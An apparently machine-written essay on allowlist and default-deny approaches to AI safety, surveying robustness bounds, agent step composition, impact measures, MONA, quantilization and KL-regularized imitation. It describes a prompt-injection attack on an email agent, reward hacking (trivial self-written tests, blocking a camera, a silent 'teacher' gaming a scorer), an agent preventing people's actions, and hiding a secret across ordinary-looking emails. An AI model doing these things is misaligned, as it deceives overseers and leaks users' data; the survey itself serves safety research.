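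Distance from the approved examples is a firmer basis for accepting an object. If a rule rejects every object more than a distance t from all of them, no search can get a more distant object accepted. This guarantee requires no training or testing. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses this kind of rule. Its optimizer may not choose a wing whose distance from the training designs, based on the 20 nearest ones, exceeds a fixed threshold. The designers don't assume the threshold is strict enough, so they use 60 external runs to check the wings that the optimizer chooses.

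A distance guarantee keeps out distant objects, but false positives may be close by. With the two spheres, suppose the approved examples are 10,000 random points on the inner sphere. A new point on that sphere is nearly always more than 1.25 away from all of them, so the threshold must be above 1.25 to accept most new points. But each approved example is only 0.3 away from the nearest point on the outer sphere, so that threshold also accepts points on the outer sphere.

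The difficulty disappears if the rule measures each point's distance from the centre instead of its distance from other points. All the approved examples are exactly 1 from the centre, so the smallest-box guarantee applies with a single feature. Refusing what is unfamiliar therefore works badly until the designers have features in which acceptable and unacceptable objects are far apart, and works well after that.

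Basing a classifier on concepts that people can name makes its rule easier to inspect, but in one study it didn't make the classifier harder to fool. *Interpretable but Fragile* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared standard classifiers with ones that first estimate such concepts and then choose a label from those estimates. The tests used pictures of birds and pictures of ten everyday categories. On disturbed bird pictures, the concept-based classifier changed its answer more often than the standard one at every strength of disturbance tested, although only one of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the everyday categories, both classifiers hardly ever changed their answers.

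The same researchers used a method that certifies a classifier's answers. It adds random noise to an input many times and lets the classifier vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two leading labels win with probabilities p and q, then no change smaller than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the winner. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this distance is about 0.23. Raising p to 0.999999 and lowering q to match only doubles it.

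This certificate is weaker than it sounds for an allowlist, because it guarantees only that similar inputs get the same label, which may be wrong. It does rule out small disguises that would get a refused poisoned burrito accepted. But when the classifier accepts a poisoned burrito, the certificate means it will accept all the similar ones too.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) prove a more hopeful theorem in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, about a classifier that gives each input the majority label of its nearest examples. If the number of neighbours grows fast enough with the amount of data, the classifier approaches the best possible accuracy and becomes as robust as it can be without losing accuracy. But it labels every input, so it accepts an object unlike anything in the data if most of the object's nearest neighbours are acceptable, however far away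 they are. To use such a classifier for an allowlist, designers would have to add a rule for refusing distant objects.

### Costs that no classifier avoids

More data and better training do not prevent every error. Zhang, Peng and Yang study an adversary who can shift any input by up to a distance r before the classifier sees it. They measure how far a classifier's error rate under attack exceeds the lowest error rate that any classifier could have without attacks. This excess comes from E, the classifier's excess over that same minimum when nobody attacks it, and B, the share of inputs that lie within r of a place where the classifier's answer changes. The excess under attack is always between (E + B)/2 and E + B.

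A classifier can reduce B by having fewer boundaries, but this may increase E. Suppose burritos spoil in a narrow range of storage temperatures but keep at temperatures just above and below it. If the classifier marks the narrow range, an adversary who can slightly falsify the thermometer reading can push burritos across its borders in both directions. If the classifier ignores the range, there are no borders there to attack, but it misclassifies every burrito in the range. Designers have to accept one of these problems, even if they know exactly how often burritos spoil at each temperature.

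The penalty shrinks as r, the adversary's reach, gets smaller, at a rate that depends on the data. In the best cases, the penalty is proportional to r. In harder cases it shrinks more slowly, for instance in proportion to r^(3/4), so halving r removes only about 40% of it. The rate depends on the feature along which the labels change most abruptly, and smoother behaviour in the other features does not improve it.

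Ordinary accuracy and robustness can also conflict. In one of the paper's examples, with n training cases, the lowest achievable excess error under attack shrinks like n^(−3/8), but only like n^(−1/3) if the classifier must also have the best ordinary accuracy. With a million cases and ignoring constants, these are about 0.6% and 1%. This is consistent with Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's result because they let the protected distance shrink near a boundary, while Zhang, Peng and Yang hold it fixed.

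In these results, a wrongly accepted burrito and a wrongly refused one count as equally bad, but an allowlist's designers can weigh them differently. Suppose that hot burritos are safe at 60 degrees or more and that an adversary can change the thermometer reading by at most 3 degrees. If the rule requires a reading of at least 63 degrees, every burrito it accepts is at 60 or more. It refuses safe burritos between 60 and 63 degrees even when nobody tampers with the thermometer, and with tampering it may refuse some at nearly 66. The designers can therefore make every unavoidable error a wrong refusal, so premise 3, that A lies inside the acceptable set, can still hold.

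Choosing that margin required knowing that 60 degrees is safe and that the adversary's reach is 3 degrees. An optimizer that can pick any object has no such limit on how far the object may differ from what the sensors show. The robot's block was far from the slot, and a margin on the camera image would not have excluded it. If the commenter remembered correctly, the joint positions did exclude it, because they measured where the block was.

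## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An allowlist can fail even if its classifier never makes a mistake, because the things it classifies may be only parts of a plan. Designers can list objects (acceptable burritos), effects (a dirty floor becoming clean), or steps (reading a file). The argument for default-deny works only if the permitted region, A, consists of complete plans and lies inside the acceptable set, G. When designers list steps, A contains every plan the system can assemble from them, and nobody has looked at most of those plans.

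*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reads a confidential file, summarizes it, and emails the summary to an outsider. The owner may have been right to approve each step, since the agent needs confidential files to answer employees' questions and email to reply to customers. But together, the steps leak the file. This is the same problem as the salt from cheese and beans, and it grows with the length of the plan. If there are ten kinds of step, people can review all ten, and even all 100 ordered pairs, but not all 10²⁰ possible plans of 20 steps.

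Dhodapkar and Pishori also compared ways of catching such sequences on 72 test runs of an agent, 38 of which they counted as violations. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 53% of the violations and 38% of the safe runs. A monitor that kept a running record, including the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool the agent had used so far, flagged 95% of the violations and 12% of the safe runs. The comparison favours the monitor because the same kind of record defined what counted as a violation. The labels also depended mostly on which tools and files the agent used, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed everything confidential from it.

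### When safe steps make a safe plan

Some lists of permitted steps do guarantee a safe plan. Here, a situation is safe if people would accept it and it would lead to no harm if the system did nothing more. If every permitted step taken in a safe situation leads to another safe situation, then a plan that starts in a safe situation will still be in one after every step, however long the plan is and however hard the system searched for it.

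The email agent doesn't meet this condition. Sending an email is harmless before the agent has read the file but may not be afterwards, so the permission to send has to depend on what the agent has read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, describes a design called CaMeL that turns the user's request into code, records where each piece of data came from, and enforces security rules while the code runs.

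A list of permitted steps may still work despite the composition objection, but only if the system's description of a situation includes everything that affects whether the next step is safe, and the designers have to know what that is.

### Listing effects

Listing effects brings the rule closer to the results people care about. A proposal of this kind from 2018 comes from TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*. (TurnTrout is the username of the alignment researcher Alex Turner.) It allows a few effects and penalizes all others. The penalty works as follows:

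1. The agent divides what it observes into objects and gives each one a probability for every class it might belong to. For example, it may think that an object is 98% likely to be a vase and 2% likely to be shards.
2. It acts, looks again, and updates these probabilities. If it has bumped into the vase, they may now be 3% and 97%.
3. It works out how much probability has moved from one class to another, which here is 0.95 from "vase" to "shards".
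4. If the whitelist doesn't contain that change, the agent loses points in proportion. With a weight of 100, it loses 95 points.

The agent can learn the whitelist from videos of acceptable changes. Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so permission to turn shards into a vase does not allow the agent to turn a vase into shards. Breaking a vase and saving one from breaking count as equally large changes under cruder measures, such as how far all the particles in the world have moved.

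Like the robot in Armstrong's grid world, the agent can still cause an unlisted effect if the reward is large enough. TurnTrout regards this as an advantage over a strict ban.

Classes are a clumsy way to describe effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that permission to paint any tile would need a separate entry for each change from one colour to another. With ten colours, that is 90 entries, and the videos are unlikely to show them all.

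A second version of the proposal avoids this by representing each object as a point in a learned feature space, where similar objects should be close together. The whitelist records the start and end points of each permitted change, and the penalty for a new change is its distance from the nearest permitted one. TurnTrout suggests picturing the permitted changes as one-way wormholes. Passing through a wormhole adds no penalty, but the agent is penalized for the distance from the object's starting point to the entrance and from the exit to its end point. If painting a red tile blue is on the list, painting an orange tile blue should incur only a small penalty.

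Shah asked what would stop a traffic-light controller from generalizing in the same way, from turning red lights green to turning green lights red. TurnTrout had no good answer and accepted that painting other tiles would still carry some penalty. Listing effects also does not remove the composition problem. Turning any one traffic light green can be acceptable, but turning the lights green on two crossing roads at once can cause a crash.

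### The test with the vases

TurnTrout tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent and one with the whitelist had to reach a goal square as quickly as possible, and neither lost points explicitly for breaking things. The test also simulated uncertainty about what each object was. At reasonable levels of uncertainty, the agent with the whitelist completed every world without side effects, while the ordinary learner broke over 80 vases.

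This shows that the penalty works when the harm is immediate, involves no other people, and consists of a change between classes the agent already distinguishes. It is weak evidence for default-deny, because a blocklist whose only entry was "breaking a vase" would presumably have done just as well. A test that separated default-deny from a blocklist would include a kind of damage the designers had not thought of. The ordinary learner was easy to beat because it had no reason to go around the vases. Neither agent was a strong optimizer looking for ways to avoid the penalty.

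### Faults in the description

TurnTrout lists many ways the method could fail, and commenters added more. Some are faults in how the system describes the world, which can allow harm even if the system isn't searching for it. Others are workarounds, which a search finds because they score well and incur little penalty. Weakening the search helps much more with workarounds than with faults in the description.

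A description based on object classes clearly misses damage to information. If the agent passes a strong magnet over a hard drive, it erases the data, but the object is still a hard drive and no probability has moved between classes. TurnTrout could not see a sensible way to represent this damage, even in a learned feature space.

The method can also fail when the system changes how it divides the world into objects. An agent may at first treat a tiled floor as one object, so it is penalized for breaking the floor up. If it later treats each tile as a separate object, it can carry the tiles away without changing the class of any object. The agent could adopt the new description because it predicts the world better, without trying to escape the penalty.

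The agent can also lose track of an object. If it doesn't understand that things continue to exist when it isn't looking, it may set a vase rolling, turn away, and later find shards and mistake them for a new object. It then has no record of the vase turning into shards.

Permitted changes can also form chains. If the whitelist allows a change from a to b and one from b to c, the agent can turn a into c without a penalty, as long as it can go through b. TurnTrout thinks this is right, because people who accept both changes should not object to the result of making one after the other.

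That is reasonable if b records everything that matters about the object, but classes often leave something out. For example, people may want a robot to pack vases into cardboard boxes before a move and to flatten cardboard boxes after it. If the robot classifies a packed vase as a cardboard box, it can flatten the box with the vase inside. Each permission is sensible on its own, but the class "cardboard box" doesn't record whether the box is empty. A clumsy robot could do this by accident, and a robot searching for the fastest way to clear a room could do it deliberately.

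Turner's later paper *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a randomly generated goal. The paper applies this method to large environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. The method doesn't require anyone to name the objects or the permitted changes, which also means it is no longer an allowlist.

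### Workarounds

The whitelist penalty has to allow for noise, because an agent's beliefs about an object fluctuate even when nothing happens to it. TurnTrout therefore reduced the penalty for shifts that were probably noise, and noticed that this gave the agent an incentive to do damage slowly. For example, if shifts of up to one percentage point per step carry no penalty, the agent can wear a vase down gradually, taking 100 steps to go from being sure the object is a vase to being sure it is rubble. Comparing the object with its original state as well as its previous one would catch this particular strategy. TurnTrout expected the problem to disappear in an advanced system whose beliefs were accurate enough to need no allowance for noise.

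Abram Demski, an agent-foundations researcher, raised a dilemma about delayed effects. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent incurs no penalty if all the vases fall over after it has finished. If the penalty covers long-term effects, the agent may cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill the patient, because a surviving patient would go on to cause many changes that aren't on the allowlist.

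Victoria Krakovna, who also works on side effects, thought that avoiding this second outcome would depend on whether the whitelist included all the important long-term consequences of success, such as longer lives. Listing them all seems hard for a disease.

### Stopping other people

The basic penalty applies to every unlisted change, no matter who causes it, so the agent has a reason to stop people from breaking their own vases. Demski considered this the most damning failure. TurnTrout calls it "clinginess" and notes that the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to put objects into some kind of protective stasis and pursue the goal around them. Demski's standard was that a safeguard should at least do no harm when designers add it to an already aligned system, but this one could give such a system a motive to take control of everything within reach.

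Clinginess starts with a description that doesn't separate the agent's effects from other people's, but this fault leads to a plan for controlling people only when the agent searches for ways to lower its penalty. Clinginess also differs from an ordinary loophole because the agent really does prevent unlisted effects, which is what the penalty rewards.

A natural fix is to penalize the agent only for what would not have happened if it had done nothing, but this can penalize it for other people's decisions. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person who previously could not reach it decides to break it. The vase would have survived if the agent had stayed still, so the agent is penalized. TurnTrout's follow-up post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, proposes a finer comparison. At every turn, the agent simulates what follows if it acts and what follows if it stops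 acting at that point, and it is penalized for the difference, excluding the effects of people's own choices.

This removes the motive to restrain people, but an agent that isn't held responsible for what people do has a motive to get someone else to break the vase. TurnTrout thought this trade-off might be fundamental, and doubted that anyone could, without making a value judgement, distinguish forcing a person at gunpoint from influencing them innocently.

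Krakovna then described a case without other people, in which the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that breaks it a few steps later. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had stopped, so a rule that compares only immediate changes at each step would not penalize the breakage. The rule would have to penalize putting the vase on the belt. But in a vase factory, the belt may carry the vase to the next stage of production, so the agent should put it there.

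TurnTrout replied that each simulation should run indefinitely, so that the breakage counts against the action that led to it, but agreed that modelling distant consequences in such detail was a lot to ask. A system that could do this, and could tell which results are acceptable, would also hardly need a list of permitted steps, because it could check the results directly.

### Listing features that may change

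Satinder Singh's group at the University of Michigan published a stricter method in the same year, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh). The paper describes the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The robot knows that it may change some features and must not change others, and it treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden. It then picks the best plan that changes only permitted features, so forbidden changes are ruled out rather than penalized as they are under the whitelist method.

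In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two others require it to move a box and open a door, and the slowest goes around the boxes but still requires opening that door. Nobody has told the robot whether it may do any of these things. Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so it first leaves out features that no worthwhile plan would change, such as a third box and another door. If it already has a safe plan, it then asks a single question about a few of the remaining features to look for a better plan.

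The robot chooses its question by minimax regret, which minimizes how much worse off it could be for not having asked a different one. Suppose its safe route takes 20 minutes, crossing a carpet would cut this to 10, and going through a door would cut it to 14, but the robot can ask about only one of the two. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden but the door was allowed, so it takes 20 minutes instead of 14, a regret of 6 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden but the carpet was allowed, a regret of 10 minutes. It therefore asks about the carpet.

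Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search, in less time. It did better than a simpler greedy method when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only a few. These trials measured the quality of the questions. The plans were safe because the robot was assumed to know every feature, predict the effects of its actions, and receive correct answers.

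In a sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that starts with no plan it knows is safe. It asks whether it may change a feature, one feature at a time, until it finds a safe plan or proves that there is none. Suppose there are two routes. Both change feature 1, and each also changes a different second feature. There is a 50% chance that the robot may change feature 1, and a 60% chance for each of the others. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for asking about the likelier features first, because a "no" on feature 1 rules out both routes.

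Both methods treat the permissions as independent, so they can allow steps that are acceptable separately but not together. The 2018 paper gives an example. A user may not mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed, perhaps because of a cat. If the robot learns separately that it may open an interior door and that it may open an exterior door, it can open both and let the cat out.

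Designers could list combinations of features instead, but 30 yes-or-no features produce 435 pairs and about a billion complete combinations. Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying in the safe direction, for instance by having the robot close every door behind it, even where it could have left one open. This keeps the cat in, but only because the designers already knew that open doors were the danger.

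### Forbidding known combinations

Companies that deploy AI agents now restrict some combinations of permissions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers an assistant that reads incoming email, has access to the user's inbox, and can send replies. An attacker can hide instructions in a spam email telling the agent to collect private messages and forward them. This attack, called prompt injection, needs all three abilities. The rule therefore allows an agent to have at most two of the following in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

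- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can communicate with the outside or change things.

The user can choose which one to give up, for instance by letting the agent read email only from close friends or send it only to trusted recipients. The order of steps also matters. An agent may browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that it permanently gives up outside communication before opening them. The Frontier Model Forum says a similar restriction may be useful for riskier tasks but warns that it can make agents less usable.

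This rule is sensible, but it is a blocklist. It forbids one of the eight possible combinations of the three abilities because security experts already knew how an attack would use it. If some other set of permissions is dangerous together, the rule allows it until someone notices. A list of permitted steps with a few forbidden combinations is therefore default-deny for single steps but default-permit for whole plans, so the cycle of patching can start again with combinations.

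### Judging whole plans

To reject combinations of steps by default as well, the system would have to compare whole plans with approved ones. Conservative planning partly does this. In one of Arbital's examples, a system watches human players run around in a game and then has to move a box across a room. The system can fly, but under a conservative plan it stays on the ground because the players did.

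Yudkowsky's aim is to have a second defence if another safeguard fails, not to cripple the system. For example, a loophole in a system's low-impact rule might make turning all available matter into pink-painted cars look like the best plan. That plan would probably include steps unlike anything anyone has approved, such as taking stars apart for material, so the system would not take them automatically.

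This works against spectacular plans because they need unusual steps. It works less well against the leaked file, where every step is routine. Arbital describes conservative plans partly as ones that resemble the "elements" of approved plans, and the leak passes that test. A test of the whole plan could also check the order of the steps, how often each one occurs, and where the data go. It would reject the leak if no approved plan had ever sent information from a confidential file to an outside address.

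But the system would refuse the leak only if it gave enough weight to the recipient's address. A 20-step plan that differs from an approved one only in the recipient of an email matches it in 19 steps. A harmless plan with the same steps in a different order might match in hardly any, if the system compares them position by position. The designers have to decide which differences matter, just as they had to choose the features of a burrito.

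The designers also have to decide where a plan begins and ends. Suppose people have approved replies that each give a customer one figure from a confidential file. An agent that sends a thousand such replies can give away the whole file, although each reply is a complete plan that closely resembles an approved one. The designers could treat everything the agent has done as one long plan, but then they would have few approved examples of that length to compare it with.

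A strict test of whole plans would also rule out much useful planning, which combines familiar steps in new ways. Krakovna similarly worried that whitelisting in general could stop an agent from finding solutions nobody had foreseen. Giving a system more freedom to recombine approved steps lets it solve more new problems, but people will have checked fewer of its plans.

### Removing the reason to combine steps

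Developers can try to train systems to have no reason to look for harmful combinations, rather than filtering the combinations. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies "multi-step reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score from an undesired strategy where at least two steps are necessary but not sufficient by themselves.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests and later for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but much too easy, so that poor programs could pass. A correctness check would have found nothing wrong with the tests, and the programs did pass them.

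Their method, MONA, trains each step only on its immediate reward, which can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model gains nothing from making the tests easy, because the reward for passing them no longer counts towards the step in which it writes them. With the same feedback, the model trained this way scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of good tests.

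In another experiment, a system had to push one box into a hole, but could score twice by first blocking the camera that watched the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the published results that ordinary training produced this trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never did and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the trick still didn't appear, but the best system did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these systems very briefly, so most had probably not learned the task yet.

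The overseer must base its estimate on whether a step looks like a good idea, without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues let the estimate depend on results, the hacking returned. MONA also doesn't fix faults in the description. If the overseer sees nothing wrong with emailing summaries to outsiders, the agent learns to email them, even though it gains nothing from planning ahead.

MONA also makes it harder for an AI to learn novel strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. AlphaGo could safely go beyond what people understood because the rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win. Without such a definition,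 an overseer who can't follow a plan may not be able to tell whether it is brilliant or only exploits a mistake in the score.

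## Weakening the search inside the boundary

The objections so far assume that the search picks the highest-scoring plan in the permitted region, A. A natural reply is to weaken the search. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without looking for ways to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A few false positives in A might then do little harm, because the system would rarely pick one.

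*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Premise 3 of the argument for default-deny requires every apple to be sound, while someone who picks at random only needs nearly all of them to be. But picking at random gives up the benefit of choosing, so designers need to know how much choosing a system can do before it is likely to pick the rotten apple.

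### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to measure this in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post about a system that prints burritos atom by atom. Let b(x) be the probability of a burrito x under a base distribution, such as the burritos people ordinarily make, and let f(x) be the probability that the system makes it. The system's "bits of unnaturalness" are the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio f(x)/b(x), so a system with k bits makes any given burrito at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

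This also limits the harm. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Since f(x) is at most 2ᵏb(x) for every burrito,

Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2ᵏ Σ b(x)c(x)

The left side is the expected cost of the system's choice, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of an ordinary burrito. Suppose one ordinary burrito in a billion is lethal and the system has 10 bits. The chance that it makes a lethal burrito is then at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million. The designers don't need to know which burritos are lethal, because the bound holds for every possible cost.

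A maximizer has no such protection. If the burrito it scores highest has a base probability of one in a trillion, choosing it takes about 40 bits of selection, and the bound on the risk is above 1 and so rules nothing out.

A quantilizer, which Taylor also proposed, keeps the number of bits low while still preferring plans that score well. It ranks the plans in the base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Plans outside that fraction get probability zero. The plans inside it have a total base probability of q, so each one's probability is multiplied by 1/q to make the total 1. The largest ratio is therefore 1/q, and the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this factor as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. Ten bits correspond to roughly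 the top 0.1%.

Taylor showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. This is because a quantilizer starts with the best plan and multiplies each plan's probability by 1/q until the total reaches 1, which maximizes the expected score when no plan's probability may rise by more than that factor.

In the earlier example with 100 features, about 1 ordinary plan in 4,000 exceeds the acceptable total of 60. A maximizer with the faulty rule picks the plan with a total of 100. A quantilizer that uses the same rule but chooses from the top 1% of plans picks one with a total of about 57 or more, and exceeds 60 only about 2.5% of the time, usually by a little. Choosing from the top 10% lowers that risk to about 0.25%. Both risks are as high as the bound allows, because all the unacceptable plans are at the top of the ranking.

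### What limits the bound

The bound multiplies the base distribution's existing risk. If one ordinary plan in 500 is disastrous, a factor of 1,024 puts the bound above 1, so it does not limit the probability of disaster.

A harder task also needs a smaller q. Suppose an ordinary plan solves the task with probability p and causes a disaster with probability r. To be fairly sure of success, the quantilizer must sample only from plans that succeed, so q can't exceed p, and the best bound on the risk is r/p. If one ordinary plan in a million works and one in a billion is disastrous, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. If only one in a trillion works, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the risk. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem with quantilizers, since designers need a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is likely to solve the task.

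A base distribution can look harmless on average and still contain rare disasters. Taylor points out that making one burrito might change the course of history for the worse, through a long chain of accidents, but is about equally likely to change it for the better. The bound counts only harms, so the benefits no longer offset them. If half of all burritos have good distant effects and half have bad ones, a single bit of unnaturalness is enough for a system to make only the bad half. The system would have to be able to predict these effects, and its score would have to favour the bad ones.

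*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves a related limit. It divides the true value of a plan into the score the system is given and an unstated part, and assumes that human demonstrations do reasonably well on the unstated part on average. If the unstated part has an upper bound, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Without an upper bound, a few wonderful demonstrations can offset terrible ones in the average, and the quantilizer loses this advantage. If there is still a lower bound, either plain imitation or plain optimization has the best guarantee. With neither bound, only imitation has any guarantee.

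Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scoring rules. In one, a car had to leave a valley but was scored on how far right it was, so an optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it earned points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned only from the best-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the optimizers on the true objective in all three games. The strictest quantilizer did substantially better than ordinary imitation with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. The theory assumes that the system can sample from the base distribution exactly, while these quantilizers had to learn it from a few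 hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

Harmless novelty also counts against the limit on bits. Any new way of making burritos produces burritos that earlier methods were unlikely to produce, so a strict limit could restrict the system to near-copies of earlier ones. Taylor saw no clear solution, because someone would have to decide which departures from the ordinary are safe. Designers of a narrow concept face the same decision when they choose its features.

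Repeated choices are a more serious problem, because their bits add up. Ten independent choices with 10 bits each have 100 bits together, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. If each burrito does its own harm, this doesn't matter much, because the expected number of lethal burritos is still at most 1,024 times the ordinary number. But that limit of 1,024 doesn't apply to harm that depends on the combination of choices. For example, suppose people begin their emails with "Hi" and "Hello" equally often. An agent that chooses the greeting deliberately uses one bit per email, so it can send a 1,000-bit secret in 1,000 emails that each look ordinary.

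Designers could instead apply the limit to the whole sequence, but then 1,000 emails would have to share 10 bits. This is the composition problem again, though here designers can at least measure it.

### Why "good enough" is not enough

A more familiar way to weaken a search is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. Unlike a quantilizer, satisficing doesn't limit how unusual the chosen plan can be.

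One version puts the limit in the score, which is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. As with filling the cauldron, the system can still go to extreme lengths to make success slightly more likely. A better version accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95. An ordinary plan can meet this threshold, but so can an extreme one with a 99.999999% chance of success.

A satisficing system can accept the first plan that is good enough, so its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of 99.9%. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan probably meets the target, so the system can stop searching and carry it out. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who suggested satisficing for this purpose, acknowledged the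 flaw.

A satisficer may also build a maximizer to do the job, because doing so is often good enough. Arbital adds that the maximizer need not be a new agent. Many steps in a system's reasoning could pick the best option as easily as a random good one, and the satisficing rule accepts either.

A quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task to a maximizer as long as doing so is rare enough in the base distribution, because it can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/q. This protection would be weaker if the base distribution came from people who routinely delegate their work to powerful optimizers.

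### Staying close to a learned imitator

Nobody has a complete list of what people ordinarily do and how likely each action is, so in practice a model has to learn the base distribution. Developers of language models often do something similar when they train a model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a penalty keeps a capable agent's behaviour close to that of the people the original model imitates.

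The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of f/b over the agent's own behaviour, whereas bits of unnaturalness use the largest value of that logarithm. If a disaster has a base probability of one in a billion, a limit of 10 bits on the largest value keeps its probability to about one in a million, but a limit of 10 bits on the average allows a probability of about 37%, provided that the agent behaves normally the rest of the time. KL divergence still guarantees that an outcome with a base probability of zero stays impossible under any finite budget.

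So it matters whether the imitator gives zero probability to things the person would never do. Training does little to ensure this, because it mainly rewards the imitator for giving high probability to what the person does. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.1%. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.001 bits, so the imitator seems very accurate. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, even though it presses the button one time in 1,000 and the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite.

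Cohen and colleagues show that the problem is worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the person's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it watches. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well. Now write a modified program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
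2. The modified program is only slightly longer, because "after E, maximize this reward" is a short instruction. If it adds 20 bits, the modified program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives about a millionth of its belief to reward-maximizing behaviour, even if the person would never behave that way.
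5. The agent starts to behave that way. This costs it at most about 20 bits in total, however long it continues, because the imitator treats each action as evidence for the modified programs and comes to expect more of the same.

Their theorem is that after any unprecedented event, some policy gets arbitrarily close to the highest achievable reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays small. The divergence is at most a constant plus the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the reward, the event, and a number that depends on the target reward and the history so far. This limit does not depend on how safe the imitated person was.

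More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe, but this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

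The theorem is about an idealized imitator that no computer can run, and it is worrying only if near-maximal reward is bad. Near-maximal reward could plausibly be bad when the score omits something people care about, for the same reasons that a search tends toward the edge of A.

### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student, and a second program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. A fixed KL budget for each conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) limited how far the agent could diverge from Mixtral's predictions of what a teacher would write. The budgets tested were 10 and 20 nats, or about 14 and 29 bits.

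The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, an empty reply scores 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the pattern, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence and continuing used almost none of the budget. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not establish the pattern as firmly, but used nearly all of its budget trying.

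A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

Another language model, comparing pairs of transcripts, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It also rated the original more complex and less predictable in 96% and 71% of cases. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average divergence per token was lower. A small penalty per token can therefore be misleading in a long task.

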